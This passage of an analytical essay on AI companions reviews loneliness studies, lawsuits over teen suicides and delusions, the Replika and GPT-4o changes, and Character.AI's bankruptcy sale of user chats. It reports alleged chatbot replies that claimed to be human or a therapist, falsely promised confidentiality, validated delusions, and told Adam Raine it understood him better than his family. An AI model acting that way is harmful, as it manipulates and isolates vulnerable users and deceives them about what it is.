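The two sets of results are consistent if chatting with a bot eases loneliness for an hour or so without addressing its cause. For example, a new student might be lonely because they don't know anyone at the university yet. Texting a classmate helps address that cause, since the two can compare lectures and might meet for coffee. Nicholas Epley, whose theory of anthropomorphism was described earlier, told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. Someone can feel heard during a conversation and still realize afterwards that nobody knows them any better.

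Students also have plenty of potential friends nearby, unlike many older people living alone, for whom the evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants and found no significant reduction in loneliness, but the margin of error was wide enough to include either a large benefit or a large harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes 291 older people living alone, among whom frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. It also describes a 12-week study of 50 people with chronic pain in which loneliness fell for those given a fuller set of daily conversations. These results are encouraging, though frequent users of the speaker may differ from others in ways unrelated to it.

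### Whether use causes loneliness or loneliness causes use

Observational studies of people who already use AI companions have found worse outcomes than the experiments. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship at the end, including some who hadn't started using it for that reason. Those who kept up a high level of use, companionship or self-disclosure had somewhat lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person explained most of the difference.

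These findings could mean that the chatbot took the place of friends, but they could also reflect users whose friends moved away during the year, leaving them with fewer evenings out, more time on Character.AI and lower wellbeing. The researchers adjusted for how people felt at the start, which helps account for users who were already unhappy but not for those who became unhappy later. They measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell before or after chatbot use rose. Initial app use did not directly predict how people felt a year later. The associations were also small, and the heaviest users were less likely to return for the second survey.

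Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, also at the University of British Columbia, surveyed 2,000 adults four times over a year, according to the newsletter selfctrl. Zhang and colleagues list this work among the studies that link companion use with greater loneliness. Repeated surveys make it easier to see whether companion use or loneliness changes first, but a third event could still cause both. A divorce, for example, might lead someone to use a chatbot immediately but make them loneliest months later.

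The trial by Fang and colleagues shows that the effects of randomly assigned chatbot features can differ from the patterns linked to how people choose to use a chatbot. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores.

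The first version of the paper, in March 2025, also reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. But the voices had changed how long people talked, and adjusting for something the treatment altered can create misleading differences. A revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The results for the engaging voice give a rough check on whether longer use made people lonelier. People assigned to that voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned to text. If longer use did make people lonelier, the engaging voice group should have ended up lonelier than the text group, and it didn't. This suggests selection, meaning that people who were struggling chose to use the chatbot more, but it isn't conclusive, since an extra two minutes a day might do too little harm to detect.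 The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in both loneliness and socialising over the month could have been due to the season.

People in the trial also disclosed more about themselves in text than by voice, and their text conversations contained more signs of emotion. This suggests that making a chatbot more human-like, in this case by giving it a voice, doesn't always draw out more emotion. People may find it easier to type a secret than to say it aloud where others can hear.

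The experiments mostly recruit ordinary adults and ask them to chat for a few minutes a day, while the people who worry clinicians may talk for hours. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a relationship-seeking chatbot lowered the emotional health of 3% of its users by half a standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else. The average would fall by 0.015 standard deviations, which the trial by Kirk and colleagues could not have distinguished from zero. If the product had ten million users, 300,000 of them would be harmed. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, accordingly treats dependency-like use as documented in some groups but not yet measured as a population-wide effect.

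Selection probably explains much of the gloomy picture from surveys, but the experiments can't show that it explains all of it. Selection and harm could both be at work in the same person, who may turn to a companion out of loneliness, feel better for an hour each night, and gradually stop answering invitations. A year-long trial that randomly encouraged some new companion users to cut back could separate these effects much better than another survey.

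Repeated use doesn't always become a habit, and products without emotional appeal can also be habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### The case for letting adults choose

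Even if AI companions do nothing for people's mental health, adults may be entitled to enjoy them. Most novels and football matches leave nobody measurably healthier a month later, and people don't have to show a health benefit to justify enjoying them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study. A nurse who comes off a night shift when her friends are asleep may want to talk about her patients. A man who has just divorced may prefer a relationship that asks nothing of him for a while. They know their own alternatives better than a researcher or a regulator does, and some people would otherwise be alone.

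This is a strong argument against treating attachment as a symptom, but a weaker defence of everything a company does to encourage it. If someone keeps choosing a thing, that is usually good evidence that they value it, but less so when wanting outlasts liking. A company that selects its chatbot's behaviour by how often users return may be strengthening the wanting. People also can't weigh a harm that builds slowly. A user who decides each evening whether to chat or go out may end up with fewer friends without ever having decided to.

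This means that what users say on reflection deserves more weight than how often they log in. It doesn't show that they are wrong about their own lives. A company could ask users, outside the conversation and not in the persona's voice, whether they would like to use the product less. Most would probably say no, since problematic use in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 1.2 after the first week, on a scale where 1 was the lowest score. Respecting the autonomy of those who say yes would mean helping them cut down, even though the company would lose some of its most regular customers.

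## Children, people in crisis and delusions

The case for letting users choose for themselves is weaker when the user is 14, is thinking about suicide or is losing touch with reality. People are vulnerable to particular things, though the word "vulnerable" is often used as if it described a fixed group. Thongbue Wongbandue, the retiree who set off to meet a Meta persona, could probably have safely asked a chatbot for train times. The danger came from his confusion combined with a persona that claimed to be a woman waiting for him.

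Vulnerability in this sense depends on how a person's state interacts with a feature of the design. That state may last for years, as childhood does, or for only two weeks. An age check therefore doesn't protect a 40-year-old who has stopped sleeping and started to believe that strangers are following him. But developers can make people less vulnerable by changing the product. In a December letter to AI companies, 42 attorneys general (2025) asserted that chatbots had also harmed people "without prior vulnerabilities". That is hard to establish, because the letter relies mostly on news reports, and some illnesses go undiagnosed until a crisis.

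Much of the evidence on serious harm comes from lawsuits. A complaint is one side's untested account. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so a settlement doesn't show that the claims were true. A finding by a judge or jury who had heard the evidence would carry much more weight.

### A child and a character

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, including one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), his mother told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot engaged in sexual role-play and presented itself as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him that it wasn't human and that he needed to talk to someone who could help, but instead urged him to "come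 home".

Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she argues that developers deliberately use human-like qualities to blur fiction and reality.

Sewell's beliefs are less clear than that argument suggests. Most 14-year-olds know that Daenerys Targaryen is fictional, and his mother's testimony doesn't show that he thought a woman was typing. He could have known that the character was software, which is all an "AI" label discloses, and still believed that it loved him.

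Younger children may make the simpler mistake of believing a chatbot is a real friend. Kentucky's attorney general accuses Character.AI's maker of exploiting "children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends'" in a *Complaint* (2026) filed on 8 January. The state points out that the app has hosted characters from *Bluey*, *Paw Patrol* and *Sesame Street*, which appeal to much younger children than Sewell.

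The complaint also quotes a help page on which the company told users that characters are "good at pretending to be real". The company was answering people who wonder whether a real person has taken over the keyboard. The answer was honest, but it shows the company knew that some users were unsure.

The attorneys general cite an advocacy group's report on accounts registered to children. In some of those conversations, chatbots claimed to be real humans who felt abandoned, which put pressure on the child to stay. The report shows what the products could produce, but not how many children believed it. Figures on use don't show that either. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and more than half used them regularly, but many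 of those teenagers may fully understand that the companions aren't human.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters, and it introduced age checks. The state of Kentucky says that children can get around the restriction by giving a false birth date, and that a feature still available to them lets them set up romantic or violent stories.

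### A person in crisis and a confidant

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. He died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm, Edelson PC, contains their account of his conversations with ChatGPT.

They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and drew him away from other people. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side that Adam showed him, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was "still here. Still listening. Still your friend." Later, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out, and suggested making their conversation the first place where someone really saw him.

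If the quotations are fair, this route depends on ChatGPT presenting itself as a better listener than Adam's family, not on Adam thinking it was human. A friend who hears such a thing can phone a parent or come to the door. A chatbot that claims a friend's place but can't act as a friend would can leave someone worse off than if they had no confidant, because they might otherwise have told somebody else.

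The complaint also describes changes to OpenAI's rules. In 2022 the system refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, according to the family, new instructions told it not to encourage or enable self-harm, but also to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to change the subject or leave the conversation. The family says Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April.

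The newer instruction is defensible because a flat refusal can feel like rejection to someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts. The loneliness experiments described earlier also suggest that feeling heard brings relief. But that relief can keep a person talking to the chatbot when they urgently need human help.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, Futurism reports. It said the family had quoted selectively from his chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay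 Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to PC Gamer.

Both sides could be right about the transcripts. A system can recommend a helpline a hundred times over thousands of messages and still generate replies that make the helpline seem second best. Earlier suicidal thoughts don't resolve the dispute either, because although they show that ChatGPT didn't create the risk, a bad reply matters most for someone already at risk.

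Fortune (2025) reports that the researcher Ryan McBain and his co-authors put 30 questions about suicide, graded by risk, to three chatbots. All three regularly refused to answer the six riskiest, but their responses to slightly more indirect questions varied. These results are useful evidence about safeguards, but testing isolated questions would probably miss what happens after months of friendly conversation, when the user also wants to know what the chatbot "thinks".

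A later suit, the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), makes the link to human-like design more explicit. It alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to imitate human mannerisms, and that this created a false sense of empathy and knowledge that led Alice Carrier, who died by suicide, to trust it too much. In the experiments on trust, warmth didn't reliably raise ordinary adults' trust over a few minutes. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on people in crisis, because it could harm them.

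### A false belief and an agreeable partner

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. A chatbot can strengthen a delusion without introducing a false idea itself. Suppose a user writes that he may have found a cure for a common disease. The system calls the idea promising and suggests reasons why it might work. Those reasons become part of the model's input, so its next reply builds on them. The user returns the next day with a bolder version, and a memory feature may add the system's earlier praise to the new conversation. Each reply can seem only slightly different from the last, although the conversation has moved far from the facts.

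A friend would usually break this cycle by doubting the idea, getting bored or asking when the user last slept. The experiments described earlier suggest that chatbots often fail to break it, particularly when developers have made them warmer or the user keeps pressing the point. Those experiments used ordinary errors and simulated users, so they are evidence for the mechanism but don't show how it affects someone who is ill.

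The lawsuits describe conversations much like the imagined one. A *Complaint* (2026) filed in San Francisco in April alleges that GPT-4o fed a 53-year-old entrepreneur's delusion that he had developed a cure for sleep apnea, and told him his work threatened a trillion-dollar industry. In Connecticut, a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Lawyers for the family say ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

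The attorneys general list other reported cases, including people hospitalized with psychosis. They quote chatbot replies such as "No, I'm not roleplaying" and "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'". Replies like these are especially harmful because some users, like Wongbandue, had begun to doubt what was happening and were asking the chatbot, which was available at any hour.

It is much harder to show that the chatbot made someone ill. People in a manic episode often sleep less, write more and have grand ideas, so the illness may cause the long conversations. Chatbots also have hundreds of millions of users, so some people will have their first episode while using one just by coincidence. One man who sued in July 2026 already had bipolar disorder, and he claims that a lack of safeguards drove him deeper into his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion,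 Self-Harm*. That claim is more modest and more plausible than saying that ChatGPT caused his condition.

A dated transcript shows which ideas came from the user and which from the system. It can't show whether the user would have recovered sooner with a more sceptical chatbot, or would have taken the same ideas to an online forum where people agreed.

### What the courts have decided

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. Judges assume at that stage that the facts in the complaint are true, so her ruling meant only that the claims could go ahead. The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had settled, and it closed the case (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2026). Google and Character.AI also agreed in principle to settle with families in other states, including Colorado, Texas and New York. Nolan reports that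 they disclosed no details and that the filings contain no admission of liability.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of the many lawsuits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families were still pursuing their cases there on 1 December. The plaintiffs now include the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

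In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT feigns compassion and uses memory to simulate a "personal" connection. It also cites GPT-4.5's success in a Turing test as evidence of how realistic ChatGPT is. This evidence is weak, because the model did well only when researchers gave it a persona written for the test.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking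 agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections didn't work as intended.

| Case | Latest step | What that step shows |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI's maker and Google | Settlement, January 2026 | Nothing about what caused the death |
| Other families against the same companies | Settlement in principle, January 2026 | No admission and no finding |
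| Kentucky against Character.AI's maker | Complaint, January 2026 | What the state alleges |
| Families against OpenAI | Still in court, December 2026 | What the families allege. OpenAI denies causing Adam Raine's death |
| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | Complaints, June and October 2026 | What the states allege |
| A woman whose former boyfriend allegedly harassed her using ChatGPT | Temporary order, April 2026 | The judge saw enough reason to keep his account locked for about three weeks, without deciding whether ChatGPT fuelled his delusions |

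Judge Conway's ruling also treated Character.AI as a product for claims about faults in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or words its characters conveyed, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. The distinction matters because American law protects speech much more strongly than it protects a faulty product. The judge said she wasn't ready to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and Character.AI stressed afterwards that she had left some of its arguments undecided, according to Legal Newsline.

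The legal scholar Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He is right about personas, since a character that tells everyone "I love you" is both expression and design. But his objection is weaker for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any messages. The ruling therefore helps to separate safeguards from content, but human-like design falls somewhere between the two.

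### Human-like design, missing safeguards and wrong content

The attorneys general's letter defines "delusional" output as anything false or likely to mislead, and includes human-like output in that definition. This makes the causes harder to separate, because it puts a wrong medical answer and a warm greeting in the same category, although a developer would fix them in different ways.

| Route | Human-like design | Missing safeguard | Wrong content |
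|---|---|---|---|
| A child | A character that claims to be human or in love | No effective age check, no alert to parents | Sexual or romantic text for a minor |
| A person in crisis | A claim to understand the user better than their family does | Nobody interrupts or reviews the conversation | Replies that endorse or assist suicide |
| A person with a delusion | A confidant that seems to share the discovery | No check on how a conversation develops over weeks | Confirmation that the cure works or the spying is real |

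If someone would have lived had the persona been less possessive, and would also have lived had a safeguard ended the conversation, then both failures were necessary to the death, and it makes little sense to divide responsibility between them into percentages that add up to 100. The same is true of a house that burns down because of a faulty heater and a broken smoke alarm. It is more useful to ask which change would prevent the most harm and what other users would lose as a result.

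Human-like design matters least when the information itself is dangerous. The attorneys general cite a medical case report of bromide poisoning involving AI use, but a plain search box that gave the same bad advice could have done the same damage. For delusions, whether the system agrees with the user probably matters more than how human it seems. Confirming a user's every theory would be harmful even if the system seemed nothing like a person, and a friendly system that disagreed might help.

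The case against human-like design is strongest for the other two routes. A persona that claims to be in love, or to be the only one who understands, gives a lonely teenager a reason to stay that plain software could not. Even then, safeguards might have prevented Adam Raine's death. His parents argue that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If they are right, OpenAI could have protected him better without changing ChatGPT's friendly manner.

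Researchers can't ethically assign people in crisis to a possessive persona, but they can write simulated users based on real cases and run each one with every combination of warm or neutral persona and strong or weak safeguards. They could count how often the system discourages the user from telling someone else. With real transcripts, they could also replay a conversation up to a critical message and compare the original reply with those from a less human-like version. Later messages would be harder to interpret, because the user would have responded differently to a different reply.

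Researchers can also test for harm by studying what happens when a product changes. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 but kept them for adults. If the chats were doing serious harm, distress should have fallen among 17-year-old users compared with 18-year-olds. Companies hold most of the data needed for such a study. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

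### Rare harm among many users

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT caused these problems, and most of these people would presumably have been in trouble without it.

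Suppose, purely for illustration, that a possessive manner made things seriously worse for one in every 500 of the first group:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.002 = 2,400 people a week

That is three users in a million. A month-long trial with 2,000 participants, like the one on relationship-seeking described earlier, would include about three people with signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The expected number of participants seriously harmed by the manner would be 0.006, so researchers would need about 170 such trials to expect one case, even if people at risk were as likely as anyone else to take part. A trial could therefore find no average effect on wellbeing even if the manner seriously harmed thousands of users.

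If the same friendly manner also persuaded 5,000 people a week to call a relative or a helpline, removing it altogether could do more harm than good. But a company can keep the persona's sympathy and remove its claim that nobody else understands the user.

Manufacturers already recall products for rare defects, such as brakes that fail in one car in 100,000. The attorneys general asked AI companies to adopt recall procedures for chatbots whose dangerous outputs the companies can't otherwise stop. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, which shows that a recall can be quick.

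## When the owner changes, sells or closes the persona

Withdrawing a chatbot quickly can protect some users but harm others who rely on it. People who have talked to a companion every night for a year may feel that the relationship is theirs, but they usually have only an account, and the company controls everything that makes the companion seem like one continuous person.

| What the user might say | What it consists of | What the company can do |
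|---|---|---|
| "That's just what she's like" | A trained model and a page of instructions | Rewrite the instructions or replace the model overnight |
| "He remembers my sister's name" | Notes and old messages in the company's storage | Delete them, or reserve memory for paying customers |
| "She's always there" | Computing power that the company pays for | Charge more for it, ration it or switch it off |
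| "I've never told anyone else" | Records linked to an account | Train new models on them, or sell them with the business |

An AI persona's personality can change for thousands of users on the same afternoon, and its memories of them can be sold at auction. Human friends also change, move away and gossip, but not in these ways.

### Replika in 2023

Replika's maker, Luka, sold a subscription for $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life that let users make their companion a "partner" or "spouse" and exchange sexual messages with it. About half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company on 3 February 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Luka strengthened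 its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide without warning, and companions that had been flirting began answering "let's change the subject".

Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote that they were heartbroken, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

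De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February. Daily posts quadrupled after the change, and the share that their software classed as negative rose from about 25% to 38%. They found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update, so the change is the likely cause. The software also classed more posts as "joyful", but many of these were mislabelled jokes, nostalgia or tips for getting round the filter. Two of the researchers read 100 posts labelled as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether.

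Reddit posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Many people were reacting as dissatisfied customers, and some may also have been grieving. These counts don't measure how common serious distress was among Replika's users, most of whom probably never posted on Reddit.

The team also asked 120 users to imagine losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn their Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47). They expected losing it to be no more disappointing than losing a favourite app or car, which suggests that mourning was more than annoyance at a lost service. In another survey, 101 users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. Participants in both surveys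 came from Replika's online communities, where devoted users gather.

An experiment with 320 users of various companion apps tested whether a company could reduce users' mourning after an update by offering to restore the old version. Participants imagined an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. Without the offer, they rated their mourning at 51 after the cold update and 8 after the one that changed nothing. With the offer, the ratings were 39 and 16, so the difference fell from about 42 points to 23. The offer also slightly worried people whose companion hadn't changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a change.

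De Freitas and colleagues attribute the mourning to "identity discontinuity", the feeling among users that the original companion has gone and something else is using its name. A refund does little for someone who feels that way, although it makes up for a missing feature.

### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

Many people used GPT-4o as a companion, although OpenAI sold it as part of a general assistant. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. The new model was more capable, but many users found it cold and protested. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired it.

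On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users fifteen days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and pointed them to newer models whose warmth they could adjust.

The 0.1% figure makes the loss look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Most users also had free accounts and couldn't choose GPT-4o, so its share among those who could was higher. But popularity is a poor guide to whether OpenAI should have kept the model. GPT-4o was at the centre of the sycophancy recall and of several lawsuits over deaths and delusions. The warmth that some subscribers missed may have been hard to separate from its tendency to agree with people who were ill.

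OpenAI's reversal in August may also have made February harder, because users had learned that enough complaints could undo an ending. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts about lost companions in five Reddit communities and found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck in cycles of trying to fix it. This seems to contradict the experiment in which an offer to restore the old companion reduced mourning. The difference may be that a button that is certain to bring the companion back solves the problem, while a vague hope of its return keeps people trying to fix it.

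### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company deal with its debts under court supervision and sell its assets. The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A company in this position has to raise money for its creditors, so it has a reason to treat its privacy promises to users as an obstacle to a good price.

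Disney made the opening bid for one part of the business, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, along with certain legal claims. Its bid left the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' accounts for other buyers.

On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court in Character.AI's bankruptcy to protect users in any sale. The company had voluntarily limited children's access, and the states feared that a buyer could reverse this, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that the company's standard contract for bidders,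 filed on 5 November, included none of them.

*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted an ombudsman to advise the court, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, but the Trustee appointed one, Lucy Thomson, on 18 November.

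By then the app had an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. The company was one day old when Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors, secret until the judge insisted on disclosure, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

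The coalition, now 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the bid. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would get chat histories, IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the terms proposed at the time would let the buyer ignore the old privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data and resell the data. The policy had told users, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

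On 2 December the company announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million, and Smirks and Pangs won the app. Reports of the app's price differ because some count only the cash. The buyer will pay $24.7 million in cash, and other consideration brings the total to over $32 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

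As of 5 December, Judge Brendan Shannon had not ruled on either sale. The court had planned to consider them on 3 and 4 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), but the hearing moved to 7 and 8 December.

The company says that "this transaction is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says that Smirks and Pangs will keep running the platform, and that the data is moving so that users can keep their characters and chat histories. It also says that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data.

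That is a real concession, but it may leave gaps. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the states had asked for more, arguing that the law bars the sale of chats that users wrote as minors. Someone who confided in a character at 16 and is now 18 no longer has an under-18 account, and a 13-year-old who gave a false birth date may not have one either. The company's announcement also describes no binding limit on what the buyer can do with adults' chats, only a commitment to "high safety and privacy standards".

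### Who hears a secret

Before Character.AI's bankruptcy, consumer groups tested one of its chatbots that posed as a therapist. It told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the line from the states' filing. Even without a sale, the promise was false because the company stored the conversation.

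Human-like design makes this kind of mistake easier. People who type symptoms into a search box may suspect that somebody keeps a record, but those who tell them to a "therapist" have reason to expect confidentiality, because human therapists owe it to their patients. A persona can create that expectation without creating any duty to meet it. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), some Replika users said they had told the chatbot secrets they had never told another person.

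A buyer also learns more from a company's chats than from its customer list. The list might show that a woman subscribed to a companion app in March, while her chats might show, in her own words, that she was thinking of leaving her husband. An advertiser, an insurer or a blackmailer could use that information, though nobody has shown that Smirks and Pangs intends any such use.

Deleting the chats may not be enough, because Character.AI trained its models on users' conversations, and models can sometimes reproduce personal information from their training data. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows where the training data came from. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, imposed a stronger remedy in 2022, when it made WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy data they had collected from young children, along with any models built with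 it. A similar order could require Character.AI to destroy the models that generate its characters' replies. This would protect the children's privacy, but adult users might lose their companions.

If the court kept every chat from the buyer, it would protect users' privacy, but they would return to a character with no record of their past conversations. The company could ask each user whether they want their history to move with the app, and delete it if they refuse. Silence shouldn't count as consent, because people who no longer use the app might never see the question.

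### Whether attachment creates a duty

A landlord can close a pub without wronging the regulars who mourn it. *Alignment Is Not Enough* argues that companion companies owe their users more, because a company's obligations should grow with the bonds it designs its product to create. It puts Replika in the category with the most demanding obligations, since the app's memory, emotional mirroring and penalties for absence all encouraged attachment. Replika's maker also promised users a companion that was "Always here to listen and talk".

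This argument seems right about where the duty comes from. It applies less strongly to OpenAI, which sold an assistant, but after the protests of August 2025 the company knew that some users were attached to GPT-4o, and it had promised them notice. The duty's requirements are harder to settle, because notice, a gentle ending and continued service differ greatly in cost and in whom they might endanger.

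Giving users notice takes a company little effort, and there is some reason to think it helps. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure than those whose companion disappeared, though this may partly be because they were already ready to leave. Advance notice of the date at least gives users the chance to save their conversations, tell a friend or end the relationship themselves.

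When the Soulmate app closed in 2023, its users organised digital funerals. *AI Gossip* (2025) reports that children were distraught at losing Moxie, a social robot for ages five to ten. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose companions that prepare users for losing them. One of their designs is a cloud with a limited lifespan, which the user knows about from the start. It encourages the user to practise skills for human relationships.

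Another complaint is that users get no farewell from their companions, but a farewell could make things worse. The message "I'll miss you" is as unsupported on a persona's last day as on any other, and a company could use the farewell to sell a replacement. The company could instead explain in its own name what is ending and why, and give users a copy of their conversations.

The duty to keep a persona available and unchanged is the most demanding and the hardest to defend. Replika's change began with a regulator's concern about children. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s was probably overdue, yet some users described it as "absolute hell". If users' grief could block such changes, the products that created the strongest attachment would be the hardest to make safe. A court also can't make a company without money run a chatbot indefinitely, and Character.AI was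 losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International.

But a safety reason doesn't justify every change a company makes in response. Italy's order covered Italians' data and concerned access by minors, while Luka removed a paid feature from adults around the world. Luka might have had good reasons for acting so broadly, such as doubts about its age checks, but it could have told its users what they were. Even a company that has to withdraw something at once can explain the decision the same day and refund people who paid for a year.

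### Personas that users could keep

Users would depend much less on the company if they had their own copy of the persona. The simplest way to provide one is an export file with the character's instructions, stored memories and chat history, which the user could load into another service. But a different model would then play the character, and it might sound wrong even with the same memories. A GPT-4o user, for example, could have saved every conversation and still lost what they liked about the model.

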